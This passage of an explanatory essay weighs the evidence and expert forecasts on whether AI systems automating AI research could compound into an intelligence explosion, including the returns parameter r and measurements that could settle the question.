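If METR is right, the fourth point now looks out of date for Anthropic. It still fits the public record fairly well, because the best score on the Epoch index has risen at a nearly constant rate since late 2024. OpenAI disputes at least the spirit of the first point. According to InfoCom, it reported in September that its systems regularly completed research tasks that would take its staff days. But those tasks are still short compared with the questions in Kirgis and colleagues' test, on which researchers spent months.

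Naam's second and third points are harder to dismiss. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas make a similar argument using their own model. They accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has required more resources than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The loop could still keep going if AI systems get better at finding ideas faster than ideas get harder to find.

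Chan and colleagues, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think this could well happen. The paper's more than twenty signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who both signed in a personal capacity, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, they write that preliminary evidence suggests a software-driven explosion is possible. Much of their evidence about automation, including the 26%, comes from the companies themselves.

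Naam and these authors disagree more about how likely an intelligence explosion is than about how it would happen. The authors also say that limited hardware, diminishing returns and the difficulty of automating all of the research could slow or prevent one. They still want governments to prepare, because there may be little time to act once an explosion begins.

Others now expect the acceleration to come soon. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a series of lectures, Christiano (2026) forecasts much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. Cotra calculates, in what she calls a naive extrapolation, that superintelligence is less than a year away if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds.

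The dispute is over whether the speed-up compounds, and a single doubling of pace can't settle it. Even with r at 0.7, full automation would eventually make software progress about 3.3 times as fast while the stock of chips kept growing. Research at Anthropic is far from fully automated and has sped up 1.9 times, which could happen as easily with an r of 0.7 as with an r above 1. Later evidence could distinguish the two, because the speed-up would level off if r were 0.7 but keep increasing if r were above 1.

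Cunningham and colleagues list measurements that could narrow the question sooner. Companies could publish how much they spend on running AI systems for research and what share of their technical advances those systems produce. They could also randomly assign research teams a newer or older model and compare the results. This would provide a measured value for the quantity missing from the calibration, in place of engineers' guesses.
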